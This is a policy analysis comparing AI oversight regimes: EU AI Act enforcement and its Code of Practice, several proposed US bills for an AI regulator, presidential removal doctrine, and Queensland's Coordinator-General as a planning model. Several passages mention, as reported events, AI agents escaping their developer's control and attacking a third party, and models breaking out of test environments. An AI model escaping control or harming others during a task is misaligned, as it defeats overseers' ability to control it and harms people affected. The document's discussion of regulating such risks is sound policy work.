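The act states the duties of advanced developers in a few general sentences, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to carry them out. The AI Office organised the drafting, and independent experts led working groups that took comments from developers, researchers, campaigners and governments. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and three dealt with safety and security (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Code of Practice Explorer*). *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, describes heated discussions around the code.

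The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory writes a safety framework, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests its model for the main dangers, and adds safeguards against misuse and theft. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. Before release it sends the Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. After release it must report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

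The Code is more of a shared plan than the White House accord, because the results go to a public authority and every signatory follows the same steps. But each company chooses its own level of acceptable risk. Two signatories could find that their models give the same degree of help with biological weapons, and one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaking the Code. The Code also sets no common limit on capability growth.

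Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

Although Meta refused to sign the Code, the law still requires it to provide the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary. For any model with systemic risk, it must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but a company that leaves out a chapter cannot do so for the matters that chapter covers. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under a code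 into account when it sets a fine.

The original act allowed the Commission to make a code binding on everyone by approving it and giving it "general validity" throughout the EU, but the July amendments removed that provision. Article 56 of the act still lets the Commission impose common rules if the Office judges the Code inadequate. The Commission would therefore have to declare the Code that Meta's rivals signed inadequate before it could bind Meta to a common text.

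### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that it went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

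The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply was optional. Under the rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", but Article 91 makes no such exception for models, and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to reply.

The Commission became blunter in September, after OpenAI's agents escaped. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on the companies' own accounts,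 according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These may prove more important than the warnings, since the Office needs its own evidence before it can credibly order a withdrawal.

### From an alert to a withdrawal

Suppose an engineer at an American developer believes its newest model gives real help in making a pathogen, and reports this through the Office's anonymous whistleblower tool. Officials then decide whether to follow up. Meanwhile, the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office, sees worrying results in published tests. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

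The Commission, acting through the Office, informs the Board and asks the developer for its test records. The records are inconclusive, so the Office consults the Board and decides to evaluate the model. The Commission adopts a decision specifying the access it needs and the deadline for providing it, and appoints an outside laboratory to help. The developer may object that the laboratory has worked for a rival, but the Commission rules on the objection.

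The tests confirm the engineer's fear. The Office invites the developer to a "structured dialogue", and the developer offers to block certain biology questions and to give only vetted laboratories the full model. The Commission decides whether that is enough. If so, it can make the promises legally binding and close the matter. If not, it can demand that the developer withdraw the model from the EU. The Commission can run tests itself, but it has no step-in power here, because only the developer can take the model off its servers. If the developer refuses, the Commission can begin proceedings for a fine.

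All this could easily take months. In an emergency, the July 2026 procedural rules let the Commission act before it opens proceedings, and even keep a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement. A developer might challenge that power, because the act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and blocking a model arguably goes beyond that. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models and that the new rules only let it do so faster.

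### Procedural rights, courts and Parliament

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the remaining file under confidentiality terms. The Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, though each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

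When the rules were in draft, CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), from a technology trade association, called for stronger rights of defence. Providers have three weeks to answer an evaluation that may have taken months, which is short, although they can ask for an extension. A recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces adds the procedural rights in EU product law where providers need them. These rights normally include a chance to comment before the authority imposes a measure, except in urgent cases.

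A provider can also challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts. The courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. When they review a withdrawal, they assess whether the decision was lawful and are usually reluctant to replace the Commission's technical judgement with their own, so a developer has a better chance of getting a fine reconsidered than the Commission's view of the danger. Bringing a case does not suspend the decision, although a judge can order a suspension. Since EU cases often take years and a model may be obsolete within a year, the ruling on suspension could matter more to the company than the final judgment.

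Parliament cannot override a decision about a particular model. It can question Virkkunen, withhold money in the budget and object when the Commission changes the threshold for systemic risk. It can also dismiss the whole Commission with a two-thirds majority, but that is too drastic for a dispute over one company's model.

### Staffing and independence

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy organisation, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A Commission official replied that the Office has 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety.

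The two counts are compatible. If both of those teams work on enforcement, the Office has 72 people for it. That is twice Touzet's figure, but still few for a task that began with letters to more than 30 companies. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees, subject to the 2027 budget. The July amendments require "adequate resources" for the Office but leave the amount to the budget procedure.

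Independence is harder to measure. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners wrote to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to ask for firm use of the new powers. They evidently expected politicians to make the important decisions. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and wants a stronger AI industry in Europe, so it has reasons unrelated to safety to go easy on a developer. It could do so quietly, because a commissioner can discourage an investigation without issuing a formal override that someone could challenge.

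American pressure is already public. When the Commission announced fines of €890 million against Google in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a "very big price". Regnier responded in September that the AI Act "is fully enforced", and he raised the possibility of recalls while discussing American developers. This is some evidence that the threat had not silenced the Commission, though a withdrawal order against one of those companies would be much stronger evidence.

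## Bills in the US Congress that would create an AI authority

Three bills proposed in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would give an American regulator statutory powers comparable to the European Commission's. Each would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). One of the three could also limit how fast developers advance, and none would override stronger state laws.

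None of these bills is law. Any that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them and may well change them first.

### The SAFE AI Act

Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November 2026. They released the text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The text is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

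The draft gives the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Companies now work with CAISI by agreement. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before deployment, including models meant only for internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

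The tests before internal use would close a gap in the European system, which probably does not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices. These tests matter because a developer can use a model it never sells to speed up its own research. An evaluator who works on site is also likely to learn of a large training run sooner than an official who waits for the company's report, and that raises p in the game between two developers.

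The government would need enough capable staff to do this work. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would reduce that need by relying on private verifiers, but a verifier that wants more business from a developer has a reason to be lenient. Government evaluators don't depend on developers for fees, although those who hope for a job at the company they evaluate might also be lenient.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. After the July escape, for example, Hugging Face might have been able to claim its losses from OpenAI without showing that anyone there intended the agents to attack it. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful even when no evaluator is watching, but it works poorly for disasters that cost more than the company owns.

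### Bounds on growth

The draft comes closest to a shared plan in its provisions on the pace of development. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to frontier development, which presumably include computing capacity. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and they call SAFE the first bill to deal directly with pacing.

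An ordinary safety test checks whether one model is acceptable. A bound on growth also sets what a company may do next and how soon, and its effect depends on what the company's rivals are allowed to do. Suppose developer A scores 150 on a capability index and developer B scores 140. If A specifies a bound of 10 points a year and B specifies 20, both reach 160 after one year, and B leads from then on because A chose the more cautious bound. Each company would therefore want to specify a high bound, and the race would continue.

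CAISI could prevent this by holding every developer to the same bound on growth. If each could gain 10 points a year, A would reach 160 and B 150 after one year. But A would keep its lead for as long as both grew at the permitted rate, which is the sort of advantage for incumbents that Mistral complains about. A common ceiling of 155 would let B gain 15 points while A gained only 5. This would be better for developers that are behind, and OpenAI's proposed limits are closer to this model, but a ceiling limits capability itself rather than its rate of growth.

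CAISI's ability to set one bound for all developers depends on how much control the companies have over the figure. The word "specify" suggests that each company would write its own bound and then have to obey it. If CAISI could only accept or reject what a company proposed, it could still push companies towards a common figure by rejecting anything above it. An express power to set the figure would be much safer legally, because a developer could otherwise argue in court that Congress had meant each bound to fit one company. The sponsors could fix this by adding a sentence saying that CAISI may set bounds for a class of developers and must consider their combined effect.

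Federal agencies normally bind a whole class of companies by making a rule. They publish a proposal, invite comments, answer the important ones and publish the final text. This often takes a year or more. All the developers would see the limit at the same time and could object to one another's arguments, but a single successful lawsuit could suspend the limit for the whole industry. Separate orders to each company might be faster, but if one company persuaded a court to suspend its order, it could push ahead while its rivals remained bound.

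Limits on inputs would be easier to check than limits on capability, because counting chips is easier than agreeing on an index of capability. But input limits would go out of date as training methods improved. If a new method got the same result from half the computing, a company with a fixed allowance could do the equivalent of twice as much training. CAISI would have to lower the allowance repeatedly, and the companies could challenge each reduction.

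### The emergency power and the 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately receive the power to issue emergency halting orders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes this as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, with civil penalties for violations and due process for companies. This power would be a better basis for an emergency order than June's export controls because it would apply to American users as well as foreign ones, and Commerce would not need to argue about whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

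Most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the act is signed. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, they would begin on 1 September 2028. If he signed it after 20 July 2027, they would begin under the next president, who takes office on 20 January 2029. OpenAI's Pachocki has warned that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. On that forecast, the limits on growth would begin after the period when they are most needed.

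Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI would need to hire evaluators and write standards that a court would uphold. But for a year and a half, the Secretary could halt a model without the federal standards or evaluators' findings that would help show whether the halt was justified. Congress could have the duty to admit evaluators take effect early and leave the standards for later, which would at least improve the evidence.

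Maloy defends the bill in the terms of ordinary business regulation, arguing that companies should show they have "done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use, with clear rules and an outside check. Jacobs points to the models that have broken out of test environments and argues that no industry gets to police itself. These arguments strongly support compulsory testing but do less to justify the limits on growth, which also depend on the claim that even a developer that tests its models carefully may be advancing too fast.

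Other critics think pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Under a ban, an authority would not have to choose a growth rate, but somebody would still have to decide which systems were too powerful.

### Licences and private verifiers

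Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the week ending 4 December. It would create a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Under the bill, unlike current practice, Congress would have authorised the approvals, and a refused company would know which law it was challenging.

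A licence keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, whereas a power to block lets the model go on sale unless an official acts in time. A licence therefore protects the public when the regulator is slow or understaffed, but the regulator's delays also hold up the developer's release. Because the approval applies to release, a licence would also do less than SAFE's tests to control a model that a company uses only for its own research.

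Schiff's argument for federal control resembles the game between two developers. In October he said that the industry faced "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary promises to hold, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Licensing would solve only part of that problem. It could stop two companies from releasing unsafe models, but both could still rush to be first in line for approval.

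The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. They introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill on 23 July, with two more members of each party. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress.

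The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that review developers' work. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the July version would mainly require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to these reviews. Duties would be tiered by a company's role. Companies that only use another company's AI would have the lightest duties, and developers in higher tiers would also have to meet every requirement of the tiers below.

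The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), defines risks to include a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It also covers unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, and lawful activity of the federal government. A company that helped the military use a model lawfully would therefore not trigger the act, however dangerous that use was.

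The July version set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) adds that the US Attorney General could enforce them, along with state attorneys general who opted in. State enforcement would partly protect the act from a president who did not want to enforce it. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities if a catastrophic risk were imminent.

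Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the approach. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he argues that nobody can write perfect rules and make them permanent, and that a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real outcomes will work better. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward the verifier that is easiest to satisfy, as it did among the credit-rating agencies that gave high grades to bad mortgage securities before 2008. The drafters evidently saw this risk, because they would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the verifiers' independence from the AI industry.

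The bill's treatment of state law caused more trouble than the verifiers did. The July version, H.R. 9925, would have barred states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The revision may have won her support from safety advocates but lost her that of Obernolte, her most useful Republican, who is still in talks with her but has not formally joined the new version.

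The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models. Signatories of the European Code of Practice can similarly accept different levels of risk. The bill is still stronger than the White House accord because the regulator could block a dangerous model.

In September, Obernolte hoped that the Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on H.R. 9925 in November and that a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December. As of 4 December, Hashim and colleagues still list the bill among the proposals under consideration.

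### The AI Kill Switch Act

After the July escape, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and his co-sponsors introduced a much narrower bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous AI system. Lieu argues that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Lieu, *House AI Kill Switch Bill Unveiled*), and he also cites the White House's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. His argument is strongest when a system is already causing harm and nobody has time to work out which existing statute might apply.

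*House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the office of Rep. Lieu, describes a bill that would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and failure to obey an emergency shutdown order up to $20 million a day.

For the smallest covered company, 25 days of noncompliance would cost a full year of that revenue. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and keep roughly 85% of it after paying the maximum penalty. A court could also order the company to comply and punish it for contempt, which would probably frighten executives more than the daily penalty. Even so, a fixed penalty becomes a weaker deterrent as the industry grows, whereas the European cap is a percentage of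 each company's turnover.

A shutdown power lets an authority direct developers but does not give them a plan to follow. An authority could use it to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it would not determine which tests OpenAI should have run before releasing them, or how quickly its competitors would be allowed to build similar agents.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, among members of Congress. Politico published it on 16 October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These companies would test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. On 5 November the firm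 described the text as an early, private draft.

Registered outside evaluators would review each company periodically. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the draft would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

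The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to issue the order. The draft would bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

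These conditions would exclude some alarming cases. A model likely to help an attacker kill 40 people would fall below the casualty threshold, and a model steadily making human oversight impossible might not pose an imminent risk on any particular day. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident had yet caused damage or deaths on the required scale. Commerce could still act on foreseeable harm, but the lack of such incidents suggests it could rarely use the power.

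Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That is a fair reading if courts uphold Commerce's export-control powers, since the department stopped two models in June by sending a letter, without going to a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

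Requiring a judge's approval could protect companies from political retaliation. Anthropic had good reason to want that protection after the Pentagon's unlawful designation, and a rival out of favour with a future administration might want it too. Approval need not be slow, because courts can issue temporary orders within days or even hours. The high thresholds and the bar on other agencies are harder to defend, because a judge could protect companies without them.

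On 30 November, Dario Amodei outlined legislation that goes beyond Anthropic's October draft. It would require risk assessments before training and let the government block unsafe models. It might also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also proposed safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before going further. The October draft is out of date if Anthropic now wants all of these measures in law.

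### The National AI Charter Authority

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, has proposed the most thorough control over the companies themselves. Under the framework she released on 1 October, every AI company would need a public charter, much as a national bank does, and would have to renew it every ten years. A National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would oversee compliance and manage federal testing. The framework has not yet been introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

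The Authority would grant charters only to companies worth less than $1 billion. Congress would approve charters for larger companies, which include all the leading developers. This would let elected legislators decide directly on each of these companies, but it would also expose each renewal to lobbying, bargaining over unrelated bills and inaction. Congress has often failed to pass its own budget on time, and a developer might reasonably worry about what would happen to its customers if its charter expired during a budget dispute.

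The conditions cover much more than safety. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and their boards would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Jayapal confirmed on 1 December that Amazon would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems, according to Saxena (2026) in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*.

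Separate ownership might stop a cloud company from favouring its own models, but it would do little to coordinate how fast companies develop them. Breaking up companies could also increase the number of developers that the Authority had to restrain. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can yet tell how many charters it would require.

### Appointment and removal

The US Constitution divides senior federal officials into two groups. The president nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms or rejects them. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under a principal officer's supervision. If a post that requires Senate confirmation falls vacant, the president can usually name an acting head for a limited time without a Senate vote.

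The June draft of the Great American AI Act would give CAISI a basis in statute and move it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that now houses it. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The director would be an inferior officer, so the Secretary could normally dismiss them unless the statute provided otherwise.

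This arrangement limits how independent CAISI could be. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that officials appointed by a department head could not make final decisions for the executive branch without review by a Senate-confirmed superior. If the CAISI director could impose a growth bound on OpenAI, the Secretary would therefore need the power to override that decision. Congress could avoid this by making the director a Senate-confirmed officer, but the president would then nominate the director and might well keep the power to dismiss them.

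The table compares the proposals. Its entries on appointment, removal and appeal follow general federal law, which applies unless an act sets its own rules.

| Proposal | Who would lead | Appointment and removal | What they could order | Who could overrule them | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary, with CAISI | President appoints the Secretary with Senate consent and can dismiss at will | Compliance with standards, bounds on growth, a halt | President | Federal courts |
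| MONITOR Act | Regulator in Commerce | President controls the department through the Secretary | No release without approval | Secretary or president | Federal courts |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Regulator in Commerce | President controls the department through the Secretary | A block on a dangerous model | Secretary or president | Federal courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | President appoints with Senate consent and can dismiss at will | Emergency shutdown | President | Federal courts |
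| AEGIS Act (Anthropic) | Commerce Secretary | President appoints with Senate consent and can dismiss at will | A halt, only through a judge | President can stop the request; judge can refuse it | Higher federal court |
| National AI Charter Authority | Head of the Authority | President appoints with Senate consent; removal depends on the act and the Constitution | Compliance with charter conditions | Congress decides on the largest companies' charters | Federal courts |

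The president has nearly complete power over a cabinet secretary. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require the Senate's consent before a president removed an executive officer. A president who disliked a halting order could therefore tell the Commerce Secretary to withdraw it, and dismiss a Secretary who refused. The statutory duties would remain in force, and a court might order the department to perform a mandatory duty, but it could rarely compel a Secretary to use a discretionary power.

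Congress used to be able to protect the members of a commission from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and many other commissions followed the same model. The Court later refused to extend it to agencies with a single head. It struck down such protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *Seila Law* (2020) and for the regulator of the big mortgage companies in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). The Court would very probably object in the same way to protecting a single AI commissioner with substantial power over developers.

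*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns commissions with several members. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the reasons the statute requires. A district judge ordered her reinstatement. In September 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to keep her out of office while it considered whether the statutory protection against removal is constitutional and whether a court may prevent an official's removal at all. It heard argument that December.

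Members of an AI commission built on the same model could expect no more protection from dismissal than the Court's final judgment leaves to Federal Trade Commissioners. Under the president's argument, Congress cannot shield people who exercise executive power, so a president could replace every commissioner who voted for a strict growth bound. Congress could give commissioners fixed terms and protect them from dismissal under Slaughter's argument. The second question also matters, because a commissioner who was unlawfully dismissed but could win only back pay could no longer serve on the authority.

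The Court has treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because of its structure and history. An AI authority would have trouble claiming the same exception, because it would be a new body whose main job was to give orders to companies. It would be safer for Congress to assume that the president can dismiss the authority's leaders and to make interference visible, for instance by requiring the Secretary to publish every override of CAISI with reasons. The president's argument would make little difference to the bills that put the regulator in the Commerce Department, because they already place it under a Secretary he can dismiss.

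In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) nonetheless argue for a new expert agency. They say the federal government has relied too long on laws written for other purposes, and that rules for a few frontier developers will leave related problems in data and cloud computing untouched. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. A new agency would improve on the June letters in all three respects, even if the president could dismiss its head, because it would still have to work under published law.

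Companies could usually challenge the agency's final decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A judge would check whether the agency had acted within its powers, followed the required procedure, and given reasons that fitted the evidence. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have also decided what an unclear statute means without deferring to the agency's view. A phrase such as "growth in capabilities" would invite disputes over its meaning, so Congress would be wise to say plainly how much of the definition it is leaving to CAISI.

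### The chances of passage

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so an AI act would need four Republican senators even if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Based on those seat counts, the sponsors would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

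Trump's opposition is therefore the largest obstacle. Associated Press reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, which he regards as critical to global competition and the stock market. In February his administration wrote to Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill that would have required little more than safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower rights. The bill failed. The White House has since used far stronger powers over developers itself, but it likes to act by letter and may not want Congress to tell it when and how to act.

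State law could divide the supporters as well. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the June draft's three-year freeze on state rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing because of the freeze. The three December proposals remove this objection but give the companies less reason to support a federal law, since developers would have to obey a new federal authority and could still face stricter rules in California.

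Democrats also have to decide who will handle the bills. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee on AI but lost the leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports one.

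## Queensland's Coordinator-General

Since 1938, the Australian state of Queensland has had an official, the Coordinator-General, who can write one plan for many organisations and make them carry it out. None of the bills in Congress would fully create such a position. The state set up the office after the Depression to coordinate public infrastructure, encourage development and create jobs, according to the office's *A guide to key functions of the Coordinator-General*. Its powers now come from the *State Development and Public Works Organisation Act 1971*, which the state parliament amended heavily in August 2026.

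Among planning bodies, the office comes closest to having all four features of a single directing body. But most of the organisations it can direct are in the public sector. It also uses its strongest powers to get private developers past slow or unwilling regulators, whereas an AI authority would mostly restrain private developers.

### Appointment and the minister's control

The Governor in Council, meaning the state governor acting on the advice of ministers, appoints the Coordinator-General. In practice, the elected government makes the choice. The Governor in Council also sets the salary and the length of the term, and can reappoint the Coordinator-General. Gerard Coggan held the office in April 2026, according to the Queensland Government Gazette's *Declaration of a Coordinated Project* (2026).

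The Governor in Council can remove a Coordinator-General for misbehaviour or incapacity, or because it considers the person unfit for the office. A US president needs no such ground to dismiss a Commerce Secretary. But these grounds give fairly weak protection, because the ministers who want the dismissal also decide whether the person is unfit. Ministers can instead let the term run out.

The Coordinator-General administers the act "subject to the Minister", currently Deputy Premier Jarrod Bleijie. Bleijie can direct the Coordinator-General to hold an inquiry or prepare a program of works. It is less clear whether he can dictate the program's contents, because the act leaves the Coordinator-General to take the steps that he or she "thinks necessary or desirable". A Coordinator-General who disagreed with the minister could rely on those words, though perhaps not for long if their term was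 about to end.

The office is a "corporation sole", which means the law treats whoever holds it as a permanent organisation that can own land, sign contracts and go to court. There is no board, so one person can decide quickly and is easy to hold responsible, but a minister who wants to influence the office has only that person to persuade.

### Who has to obey

The act gives the Coordinator-General power over each "local body". Despite the name, the term covers organisations that work across the whole state: government-owned corporations, statutory bodies, other bodies established under an act, and companies wholly owned by the state or by councils. The Queensland Coordinator-General's *Getting ‘works’ done* confirms that it also covers elected councils.

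Local bodies, heads of government departments and most other public officials must cooperate with the Coordinator-General. They have to confer when asked and hand over information that would help the office do its job, unless another law requires secrecy or the minister exempts them in a particular case.

An ordinary private company is not a local body, but it can come under the office's orders if it has agreed to carry out works for a local body, or if it wants to build in a "state development area", a zone the government sets aside for industry or infrastructure. The Coordinator-General writes a development scheme for each zone, and ministers approve it. The scheme overrides council plans within the zone, and a company needs the Coordinator-General's permission for the kinds of development the scheme controls.

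Landowners can claim compensation if a scheme lowers the value of their land and the Coordinator-General refuses to let them go ahead with certain developments affected by the scheme. If the land was worth $5 million just before the scheme and $3 million just after, the claim starts at $2 million and is reduced for benefits such as a new road next door. An AI developer ordered to hold back a finished model might ask for similar compensation, and a legislature would have to decide whether to provide it.

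### A program of works

The shared plan in the 1971 act is the "program of works", a schedule of public projects for all or part of the state over a set period. Suppose a port corporation, a state-owned railway and a council all intend to build for the same new mine. Without a program, the port might finish in 2028 and the railway in 2031, so the port would stand idle for three years. A program could delay the port, bring forward the railway and set a deadline for the council's road.

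The Coordinator-General can start a program without being asked, and must do so if the minister directs it. The office collects details of all the works each body proposes for the period, and can make officials verify them by statutory declaration, a formal statement that it is an offence to falsify. It then chooses which works to include, and can add works that nobody proposed or use them to replace proposed ones. It can also plan who will carry out each one. It has to consider employment, a fair spread of money across the state, and ways to stop public bodies from duplicating one another's services.

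The program next goes to the minister. If the minister approves it, he or she passes it to the Governor in Council. If the Governor in Council objects, it returns the program with comments, and the Coordinator-General makes the changes he or she considers warranted and resubmits it. If the Governor in Council approves the program, it can publish a notice in the government gazette. Once the notice is published, the program binds the Coordinator-General and everyone else involved in it.

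After publication, nobody can modify the works without the Coordinator-General's consent. The Coordinator-General can alter the program alone only if the change adds no more than $50,000 in spending, or another amount set by regulation. Because $50,000 is a small sum for public works, the minister has to approve nearly every revision that adds spending, unless a regulation has raised the limit. An AI authority with a consent rule this strict would lose some of a standing body's advantage over fixed rules.

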